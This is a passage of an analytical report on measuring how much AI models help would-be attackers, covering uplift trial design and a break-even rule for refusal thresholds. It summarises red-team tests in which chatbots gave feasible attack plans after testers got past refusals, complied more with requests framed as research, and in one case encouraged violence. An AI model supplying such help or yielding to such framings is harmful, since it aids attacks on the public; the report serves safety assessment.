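Laboratory automation could lower the physical barriers to an attack. Anterola and colleagues point to LabOS, which connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots to help people with laboratory work, and to the Virtual Lab, in which a team of AI agents designed 92 small proteins that experiments then validated. None of the systems they discuss has carried out a complete harmful project. They conclude that the physical barriers are real but weakening, and that assessors should assume they will hold only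 for a limited time and keep checking whether they still do.

In the ten-step example, each physical step that a machine completed with 95 percent reliability would nearly double the novice's chance of finishing. But he would need access to the machine. A company that runs an automated laboratory can check its customers and refuse suspicious orders, much as an AI developer can. Someone who owns the equipment faces no such check. For each physical step, an assessor should record whether automation can do it reliably, who controls the equipment and what they would notice.

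## Designing uplift studies that resemble real attackers

An uplift study measures how much better people do at a task when they can use an AI model. The calculations in earlier sections had to assume a value for that gain, which a study can measure. But researchers can't recruit attackers or ask anyone to build a weapon. They recruit volunteers, set harmless substitute tasks and decide how long everyone keeps trying, so an assessor must judge which attackers, if any, the result describes.

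### The main trials

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure of success was completing three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

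*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on computer-based tasks. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. According to the blog post *Novice Uplift?*, accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it, so even the assisted novices got most answers wrong. They still outscored experts on three of the four problem sets with an expert comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

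*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Four of the five with AI finished a three-day task within two attempts, compared with three of the five without it.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, with 157 participants tested between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with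 or without AI.

| Trial | People | Time allowed | Result with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 156 hours over eight weeks | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Up to 13 hours per task | About 17% accuracy | About 5% accuracy |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | About three days, two attempts | 4 of 5 finished | 3 of 5 finished |
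| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Eight hours | Novices 18 points higher on the easiest attack | – |

AI developers and governments run trials too. Anthropic held two for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's results, participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures in a written laboratory plan, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete plan. Participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, which suggests that these scores are noisy.

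The UK AI Security Institute's results are more worrying. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for an advanced laboratory procedure with AI as with the internet alone. Planning is done on a computer, so this fits the other trials, where AI helped more with computer work than with physical laboratory work. But the institute also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI.

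### Whom to recruit

Active Site accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Undergraduates made up 81 percent of the group, and half the group came from biological sciences. The participants fit the companies' descriptions of someone with a basic technical background fairly well. It is less clear how well they represent lone attackers, because terrorism records rarely include attackers' fields of study. Participants also had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, which excludes many people with jobs.

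In the computer-based study, 47 of the 57 novices could program in Python and some participants had experience testing language models, so the group was probably better than most people at getting useful answers from an AI model. By contrast, 40 percent of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) centres on one researcher with a background in systems engineering and no hacking experience. One person's success can show that something is possible, but not how often it would happen.

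The RAND trial has the most useful design for an attacker model because it recruited people at different skill levels and reported results separately for each level. A trial should also record each participant's training, field of study and experience with AI, even if it is too small to analyse every group. An assessor can later match the participants to a different population.

### What the control group may use

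Active Site blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search engines. It also stopped both groups from posting on forums or messaging anyone. In exit surveys, only four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI for the study, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting this kind of test, warns that control participants may use AI at home or pick up AI advice from other participants. Even a little of this makes AI's effect harder to detect. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed without AI and 10 percent with it. If a fifth of the control group used AI, its success rate would rise to 6 percent, and researchers would need about 720 people in each group, instead of 435, to detect the difference reliably.

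Blocking all human contact makes a trial less realistic, because some lone attackers get help with their preparations. The ban probably lowers success in both groups, and it may also exaggerate uplift, since a chatbot is more useful to someone who can't ask a person. A more realistic trial would let both groups use forums and email, under supervision, and vary only access to AI.

A trial whose control group has no AI measures everything AI adds. An assessor deciding whether to release another model also needs to know what it adds beyond the models people already have, which requires a third group with access to those models. Adding another model is cheap once a trial has recruited its participants, according to lessons published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, from a co-author of the Active Site study. The extra group still needs enough people to give a clear answer.

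### How long to run

In the 1,000-starter example with the wide spread, only about 125 people last eight weeks, so a participant who attends the whole Active Site trial represents the most persistent eighth of starters. With the narrow spread, the same participant represents the most persistent 4 percent.

This comparison uses calendar time. The trial's 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, or about 20 eight-hour days. If the example's days were full working days, about a third of those who start would work that long. An assessor has to choose either calendar time or hours worked before combining a trial with a persistence distribution.

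Short trials mostly measure how well people get started. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each simulated attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI may have given novices both basic skills and the motivation to continue. An eight-hour trial can't show whether that motivation would last a month.

More time could make the measured uplift larger or smaller. Scale AI, which ran the computer-based study with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found the largest gaps between people with and without AI on longer and more complex tasks. At Los Alamos, the gap narrowed after a second attempt. Three of the five people with AI and one of the five without it succeeded on the first attempt, and the second brought the totals to four and three. With so few people, this could easily be chance, but it is what one would expect if persistence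 can replace some of the help from AI. In that case, the first-attempt result would be more relevant to impatient attackers.

Measuring time to completion can reveal uplift that the final success rate misses. Active Site's AI group completed the cell culture task about six days earlier on average than the control group. In the 1,000-starter example, cutting a task from 36 days to 30 would let about 35 more people finish before they quit. Hong and colleagues also plotted the share of each group that had succeeded by each day of the trial. These plots come closest to measuring the time-cost curves in the uplift equation.

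### How to reward effort and treat dropouts

Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. Of the 153 participants, 128 (84 percent) attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. This retention is evidence of good management and regular pay, not of how long attackers would persist. By comparison, only 13 percent of the starters in the 1,000-starter example would still be working.

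Pay can also affect how hard participants try. Most participants on the written tasks in the computer-based study were staff on hourly pay with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to spend many hours on a difficult problem. A large bonus for success would encourage effort, but it would also tempt the control group to use AI in secret, so researchers would need to monitor participants more strictly. They could randomly vary the bonus to see how much effort changes the result.

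Money doesn't reproduce an attacker's motive, and a volunteer has no reason to fear arrest.

| | Trial participant | Lone attacker | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Pay, interest | Belief, grievance or a wish for status | Too low for the most determined attackers |
| Risk | None | Arrest or injury | Too high |
| Equipment and materials | Supplied | Has to find and pay for them | Too high |
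| Help from other people | Forbidden | Available to some | Too low for those who have it |
| Time | Up to eight weeks | Usually less, occasionally years | Too high for most, too low for a few |

These errors don't necessarily cancel out, but most of them affect both groups, so the estimated uplift can be more reliable than either group's success rate. This is true only if AI helps a frightened person working in secret about as much as it helps a student in a well-equipped laboratory.

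Researchers usually keep dropouts in their assigned group and count those who left without succeeding as failures, which preserves the benefit of random assignment. On the cell culture task, this method gives success rates of 69 percent with AI and 55 percent without, a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance. Among participants who met the attendance requirement, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, and the difference was significant.

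An attacker model should use figures closer to the second pair, because the persistence distribution already accounts for people who quit. An assessor who also counts dropouts as failures adjusts twice for quitting. The resulting error would be small for Active Site but serious in a trial that lost half its participants.

Excluding dropouts can also bias the results. If AI helped struggling participants persist, those who stayed in the AI group would be weaker on average than those who stayed in the other group, and AI would look less useful than it was. Researchers should therefore report when and why people left each group. In the Active Site trial, 13 people with AI and 12 without it missed the attendance requirement, so there is no sign that AI affected persistence, although hourly pay could have hidden an effect.

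### Whether safeguards are on

Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that its human tests generally used an early version of the model trained not to refuse requests. Such tests come closer to measuring what a model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards.

In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met a refusal, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-up requests. A small gain in that trial could mean that the models had little to offer, that the refusals worked, or both. In the computer-based study, by contrast, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

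Ideally, a trial would have three groups: no AI, AI with safeguards, and AI without safeguards. Comparing the first and third groups would measure how much the AI can help, and comparing the two AI groups would measure how much the safeguards delay people. But ordinary volunteers may accept the first refusal, and a determined attacker would not, so the developer would still need a red team to estimate how long the safeguards would delay one.

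### How many people a trial needs

A study's *power* is its chance of detecting a real effect. The table gives the number of people needed for 80 percent power, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 15% | 141 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |

Active Site's trial was therefore about large enough to detect a quadrupling in the success rate, but far too small to detect a doubling. Hong and colleagues expected 19 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. Their main result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. "No significant difference" is a fair description of this result, but the result doesn't justify entering zero uplift in a risk model.

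The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about $12,400 per person. At that rate, two groups of 435 would cost nearly $11 million. The real figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

A cheaper option is to measure how far participants get as well as whether they finish. In Active Site's study, Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are not independent. But the researchers also used a statistical model of progress that accounts for the order of the steps, and for each task it gave a probability of between 81 and 96 percent that AI had a positive effect.

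Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. An assessor shouldn't apply that figure to a whole project without checking how the project's steps combine. If a project required success at five such tasks, and AI independently made success at each 1.4 times as likely, finishing the project would be more than five times as likely.

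Romero-Severson and colleagues reject the search for statistical power, arguing that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much. They recommend describing in detail where participants get stuck and how they use the AI. This approach is good for finding bottlenecks. For example, their pilot showed that an early version of the AI tool kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But it can't establish a success rate. Three successes out of five are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 15 to 95 percent, and staff helped participants who got stuck.

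### Reweighting the results

When participants differ from attackers in ways the researchers recorded, an assessor can partly correct for this by *reweighting*. The method divides people into groups by skill and time invested, takes each group's success rate from the trial, and averages the rates using the groups' shares among attackers:

Success rate among starters = sum of (share of starters in a group × success rate of that group)

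Suppose that in an eight-week trial, 2 percent of people with AI succeed by week two, 8 percent by week four and 20 percent by week eight. Without AI, the rates are 0, 2 and 10 percent. The table applies these rates to the 1,000 starters with the wide spread, using the rate for the last checkpoint each person reached.

| When the starter stops | Starters | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
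| Before two weeks | 589 | 0% | 0% |
| Two to four weeks | 165 | 0% | 2% |
| Four to eight weeks | 121 | 2% | 8% |
| After eight weeks or more | 125 | 10% | 20% |
| All starters | 1,000 | 1.5% | 3.8% |

Reweighting reduces the absolute uplift from 10 percentage points to 2.3, because most people quit before AI can help them finish. The relative uplift rises from a factor of 2 to about 2.5, because AI helps most with fast completions.

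The assessor can correct for skill in the same way. Suppose half of the trial's participants had relevant training and were three times as likely to succeed as the others, both with and without AI. Their success rates would be 30 percent with AI and 15 percent without, compared with 10 and 5 percent for the rest. If only 50 of the 1,000 starters have such training, and they are no more persistent than the others, the uplift falls again, to about 1.3 points. If they are more persistent, with a median of 30 days instead of 10, it is about 1.5 points. In this example, the correlation between skill and persistence affects the estimate less than their separate distributions do.

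Reweighting makes estimates less precise. Only nine people in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks, and dividing them by skill, persistence and AI access would leave most groups with one success or none. The assessor would do better to reweight a more common outcome, such as completing one task or an intermediate step. For this reason, Hong and colleagues compared subgroups only on the cell culture task. They found no clear evidence that prior biology experience changed the benefit of AI.

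No weighting can represent people who weren't in the trial. An eight-week study has no data on the 27 starters who would last 180 days, and the table counts them as stopping at eight weeks. Extending the curve to cover them is a guess that the model should include as a separate assumption. The effects of motive and fear, which no volunteer shares with an attacker, also need separate assumptions.

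### Should trials recruit experts instead?

Critics of novice trials argue that experts matter more because they will benefit first, since an expert knows what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. By the time a novice can complete a difficult project with AI, people who lacked only one or two skills may have had the help they needed for a year or more. A developer that waits for a novice trial to show danger would then act too late. Some past attackers weren't novices, including Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right that he mailed the anthrax letters.

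Some evidence supports this view. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which experienced teams made sizeable gains with AI, while less skilled teams got weaker results. But the 120 teams that used AI agents chose to, so they may have differed from the other 958 in many ways.

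Other results point the opposite way. Novices gained more than technical participants on RAND's easiest attack. Anthropic also reports an exercise in which PhD biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on a defensive plan. Two teams included specialists in the subject, and three had only general biologists. Graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart by their work, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. However, the exercise had no group without AI, and PhD biologists know far more biology than novices do.

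One reason to study novices is that Righetti's hypothetical AI model would enable far more science graduates than specialists to do the laboratory work. At Righetti's original rates of attempted attacks, it would add about 0.06 capable graduates a year who attempt one, nearly seven times the 0.009 for specialists.

The result reverses for a weaker model. Suppose it raises specialists' chance of success by 10 percentage points but graduates' by only a tenth of a point. It would add 0.0045 successful specialists a year and 0.0006 successful graduates. So the two sides disagree partly about timing. Expert trials are better for early warning, and novice trials are better for finding out when the much larger group becomes dangerous. Neither of the laboratory trials described here recruited people between these groups, who have some training but not a full set of skills.

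Expert trials are harder to run because there are fewer experts and they differ so much. A crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, avoids some of this difficulty by comparing people with themselves. If the same person's two scores have a correlation of 0.6, the trial needs only about a fifth as many people as one with separate groups. Half of the experts should use AI first, since learning from one task may help with the next. This learning is a bigger problem for novices, who improve quickly.

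### What 2025 results say about current models

Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025, and a later analysis suggests the results would be different now. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined chat logs and laboratory notebooks from the trial. They focused on the DNA assembly task, which begins with planning that can be done entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 used a workable plan in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

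In the original figures, 56 people appeared to have made the right choices, and most of them then failed in the laboratory. On the new count, up to 41 percent of those with a workable plan succeeded. If all 60 had had such a plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 32 percent of the AI group would have completed the task, instead of 16 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. But the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make. The newer models also handle poorly written questions better.

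Manual work remains a barrier, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found AI was helping professional researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere. We therefore shouldn't assume that laboratory success has risen as fast as scores on written tests.

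Cyber results have gone out of date much faster. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues retried the RAND challenges with an AI agent running models available in April 2026. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple instructions and occasional help when a program froze. Months earlier, people with chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. Assessors therefore can't use the chatbot trial as evidence that novices gain little from current AI. New trials should give participants agents and include defenders who try to stop them.

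Forecasts are a poor substitute for new trials. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts before the Active Site results came out. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 percent. After seeing the results, respondents expected only 7 percent to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. They made that forecast long before the analysis of the models' mistakes, so it may be too low by as much as the first was too high.

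The survey also gives a rough idea of how much a trial should change a risk estimate. Respondents put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3 percent, and lowered it to 0.2 percent after the trial. They would put it at 0.7 percent if a repeat found that AI raised success from 5 to 25 percent. They therefore judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double their original estimate of the overall risk, which also depends on accidents, intent and everything else an attacker needs.

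Uplift trials are too slow to run for every model release. A team of four spent more than a year preparing Active Site's trial, and developers released four leading models while it was running. METR recommends running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests in between. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, which is reasonable as long as a recent trial tested a model of similar ability.

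Until someone repeats the laboratory trial, its most durable result is the control group's success rate. Better models don't change what people can do without AI, so 6.6 percent remains a useful baseline for students with eight weeks, free equipment and no fear of arrest. The AI group's 5.2 percent was measured with models that are now more than a year old.

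## Setting refusal thresholds

A developer has to decide which questions its AI model should refuse, and it rarely knows who is asking. A question about a dangerous chemical can come from a student, a safety officer or someone planning a murder. With a model of attackers' skill and persistence, the developer can compare the harm that answering would enable with the benefit everyone else would lose from a refusal.

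### A break-even rule

Suppose everyone who asks a given question has to get the same response. The developer should refuse when:

q × Δp × H > (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of askers who intend serious harm, Δp is the amount the answer adds to each such asker's chance of success, H is the harm from one success, and b is the benefit each legitimate asker loses when refused. H and b must be in the same unit.

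Suppose a million people ask the same question, and ten of them intend harm. The answer raises each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 10,000, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Answering everyone then causes one expected death, which the developer has to weigh against the benefit to the other 999,990 people. If we value preventing a death at $10 million, close to the figures US regulators use, the answer has to be worth about $10 to each of them on average to break even. The developer should answer if that saves a typical legitimate asker an hour of work, and refuse if it only satisfies a passing curiosity.

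The number of askers doesn't affect the decision if the share of attackers stays the same. With a billion askers, answering would cause 1,000 expected deaths, but the benefit would also be a thousand times as large.

Assigning a dollar value to these deaths is contestable, because most of the people who would die never agreed to the trade. A developer that weighted their deaths ten times as heavily would need a benefit of $100 per person before it answered.

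### Which inputs matter most

A tenfold change in q, Δp or H changes the break-even benefit about tenfold, so the most important input is the one with the widest plausible range. The ranges are illustrative, and each row changes one input while keeping the others at their original values.

| Input | Low value | Break-even benefit | High value | Break-even benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askers who intend harm | 1 per million | $1 | 100 per million | $100 |
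| Added chance of success | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.10 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 |
| Deaths per success | 10 | $0.10 | 100,000 | $1,000 |

Of the inputs, deaths per successful attack varies most between subjects, and a developer can usually tell which subject a question is about, which is a good reason to set the strictest rules for weapons that could kill thousands. Within a single subject, the added chance of success is probably the hardest input to estimate. Even in the largest laboratory trial, run by Active Site, the plausible range for the success rate with AI on a typical task was 0.7 to 2.6 times the rate without it.

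Companies can partly measure the share of askers who intend harm. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002 percent, or 20 per million. That would be only about five conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 47 per million. The figure also measures election abuse, which is a different problem from violence, as a share of all conversations. The share with bad intentions could be much higher among people who ask a specialised question about a dangerous subject.

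A claim people make about themselves should change the estimate only if attackers are more or less likely than others to make it. If 60 percent of legitimate askers and 60 percent of attackers claim to be researchers, the share of attackers among those who make the claim is still 10 per million. An open threat does change the estimate. Suppose one of the ten attackers states his intention, and one of the 999,990 others says the same thing as a joke or a test. Then half of the people who say it mean it, and the break-even benefit rises from $10 to $1 million.

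### What a refusal prevents

The simple rule counts all the harm that answering would cause, but a refusal prevents only part of it, because someone who is refused can try a search engine, a book or another AI model. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories promoting uncensored AI models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that extremist organisations were using such tools. It is unclear how many attackers would turn to these alternatives.

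The effect of a refusal also depends on the attacker's persistence. Suppose that nine of the ten attackers are casual and one is persistent, and that the persistent one accounts for most of the danger. A refusal removes 90 percent of the help the answer would have given the casual attackers, because most of them give up. It removes only 20 percent for the persistent attacker, who usually finds the information elsewhere.

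| Attackers | Added chance of success for each | Expected deaths if answered | Deaths a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 casual | 1 in 90,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 persistent | 9 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| All 10 | 1 in 10,000 on average | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The refusal prevents about a quarter of a death instead of one, so the break-even benefit falls from $10 to $2.70. Two-thirds of the prevented harm would have come from the one persistent person, even though the refusal usually fails to stop him. If it had no effect on him, the break-even benefit would be $0.90.

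A delay can help even when the person eventually gets his answer, because some people quit during the extra time and others get caught.

Legitimate askers have alternatives too, so b should include only what they can't easily get elsewhere. If anyone could find the same answer in five minutes, refusing would prevent almost no harm and deprive legitimate askers of almost nothing.

### Judging conversations and accounts

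A developer that judges every message separately can miss a dangerous project, because a series of questions can reveal much more about the person asking than any single question. Suppose a project involves ten questions, and each answer raises an attacker's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. If a million people ask the first question and ten of them intend harm, the break-even benefit is $1, so an answer worth $2 to the average legitimate asker is worth giving.

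By the tenth question, most people with an ordinary reason for asking have stopped. If 1,000 legitimate askers and five attackers remain, the share who intend harm has risen from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200. The break-even benefit is now $500, so the developer should refuse the tenth question even though it was right to answer the first.

Later answers may also add more to the chance of success than earlier ones. In the ten-step project from earlier sections, suppose an AI model raises a novice's chance at each step from 50 to 80 percent. Help with only one step raises his chance of finishing by about 0.06 percentage points. If he already has help with the other nine, help with that step adds about 4 points, nearly seventy times as much.

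Testers have begun to examine whole conversations. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, describes a method for judging whether a chatbot interrupts, sustains or intensifies a conversation about extremist ideas. ISD looks separately at how chatbots introduce such ideas, reinforce them and encourage harmful behavior. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark, being developed with the Christchurch Call Foundation, that simulates conversations in which someone might be moving towards violence. Both projects concern motive as well as information, so they could detect changes in intent and persistence that a test of technical answers would miss.

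### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's stated policy is close to the break-even rule. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. It says some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most people asking mean harm, because the potential harm is low or the benefit is high.

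In the one-in-a-million case, if each legitimate asker gains $10 from an answer, refusing is justified only when the answer would add about one expected death per attacker, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people. Very few answers could do that. An exceptional answer about a weapon that could kill a million people might, since it would only need to raise each attacker's chance of success by 1 in 1,000,000.

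For such weapons, Anthropic wants Claude to follow a fixed rule rather than estimate the odds of misuse in each conversation. Claude is meant to withhold real help with causing significant loss of life even when the user probably has a legitimate purpose, such as vaccine research. The rule will sometimes be wrong, but it is harder to argue with, and a model's estimate of someone's intentions could easily be off by a factor of ten.

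Anthropic also lets Claude's answer depend on where it is deployed. If a company's instructions say that Claude supports intensive-care teams, Claude should be more willing to answer medical questions that could be dangerous to answer elsewhere. In the rule, this setting lowers q and raises b. The company can also tell Claude to treat every user as an anonymous member of the public, whatever they claim about themselves.

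In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its public framework for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to follow users and developers except in specific categories that require refusal or *safe completion*. A safe completion gives the harmless part of an answer and leaves out the dangerous detail. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that people should have broad access to AI so that they can use it in areas such as health, science and education.

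Categories are easier to apply consistently than estimates of who might be asking, and easier for outsiders to check. But neither company publishes the share of attackers or the added chance of success that would justify a category, so an assessor can't tell how either would respond if new evidence doubled the estimated number of persistent attackers.

A written policy is only a statement of what the company intends. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match the constitution, so assessors also need to test how Claude behaves.

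### What chatbot tests measure

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that each produced feasible information for an attack in less than 12 hours. Two of the plans were meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to damage the electrical grid. In every case, safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the testers got past them. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

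The information wasn't new, but GAO found that the chatbots could turn it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Suppose the planning takes six weeks without AI and 12 hours with it. In the 1,000-starter example with the wide spread, about 169 people would persist for six weeks, while almost 900 would persist for 12 hours. Many more people would finish a plan, but many of the extra planners would probably quit when they had to obtain materials or take a personal risk. Confirming the time saved would require a second team working without AI, and GAO's investigators may be better at this work than most attackers. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

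Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark pilot, published in July 2026, measured something closer to a casual attempt. It put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, asking each question once and accepting the first response. The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent of cases, they began with a refusal and then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave help beyond what the testers considered easy to find through a web search, so roughly a quarter of the responses that weren't full refusals added little or nothing to what a search would turn up.

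The models also relied heavily on what users said about themselves. They complied with 17 percent of requests when testers stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when testers presented the requests as research. Some difference is reasonable, because an open threat is strong evidence of intent. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, so the claim alone is a poor reason to answer a question too dangerous to answer for the public.

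Refusal rates also varied by weapon. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining guns. A lower rate for knives fits the rule, since a knife attack usually kills few people and needs little technical help, but the low rate for chemical weapons is much harder to defend.

In October, Tech Against Terrorism published results for more than 130 models, and 60 percent failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Under this strict standard, a model that gave such an answer to only 1 in 200 relevant requests would have a 78 percent chance of failing a test with 300 such requests. The result is therefore more useful for assessing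 an attacker who keeps asking than one who asks once.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes a fourth test, in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios in late 2025. Eight of the ten chatbots they tried would help plan violence.

| Test | What the testers did | Main result | Most similar user |
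|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Kept trying, for less than 12 hours per chatbot | All four gave feasible plans | Fairly determined adult |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July | Asked once and accepted the response | About a third of responses useful | Casual user |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October | Made hundreds of requests | 60 percent of models failed | Someone who asks many questions |
| CCDH and CNN | Posed as 13-year-old boys | Eight of ten willing to help | Young user with no training |

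These results show that safeguards often fail, but they do not measure uplift, because nobody in these tests tried to carry out a project, with or without AI. Tech Against Terrorism came closest to providing a baseline. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, it ran equivalent web searches and graded each model's response against what a competent person would have found in a similar time. By this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information.

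The graders were only comparing texts. An answer that is better than the search results may still make no difference to someone who lacks the materials, misunderstands it or could get the same help from a rival chatbot. In Active Site's trial, most people who had a workable plan for DNA assembly still failed in the laboratory. An assessor who used the figure "a third of responses" as the added chance of success would greatly overstate the risk.

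Tests of this kind can also miss real help. A single question with no follow-up poorly represents a person who works with a chatbot for months. A comparison with web search would also count encouragement as no uplift because it contains no information, even though it could persuade a hesitant person to continue. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that one chatbot actively encouraged violence in seven of the CCDH's test cases.

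### Safeguards for different kinds of user

Since refusals mostly stop casual users, a developer needs other measures for people who keep trying. Nobody has measured how well each safeguard works on each type of attacker, so the table gives the effects an assessor would expect from the evidence on skill and persistence.

| Measure | Casual user | Persistent novice | Trained specialist | Main cost |
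|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Often end the effort | Mostly delay it | Little effect, since he needs less help | Legitimate users lose answers |
| Monitoring | Little to observe | Many messages over months may reveal a pattern | His questions look like ordinary work | Privacy |
| Bans | Often end the effort | Delay it until he finds another model or account | Short delay | Mistaken bans |
| Identity checks | Put many people off | Put some off and help investigators | He can pass | Privacy; people without documents lose access |
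| Trusted access | Keeps him out | Usually keeps him out | He may qualify | Paperwork; independent researchers may not qualify |
| Reports to police | Mostly false alarms | Can stop the whole project | Works only if he reveals his intention | Investigations of innocent people |

Under *trusted access*, a developer gives verified professionals help that it refuses to the public. Its main benefit is that fewer professionals are refused help with legitimate work, but it provides little protection against a specialist with a legitimate job. Bruce Ivins, who mailed the anthrax letters if the FBI was right, would have passed almost any check of his qualifications.

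Persistent novices are probably the easiest attackers to find through monitoring, because they need the most help and leave the longest record. Monitoring prevents harm only if the developer then responds effectively.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but had not told police. Digital Public Square says OpenAI's safety team had recommended doing so.

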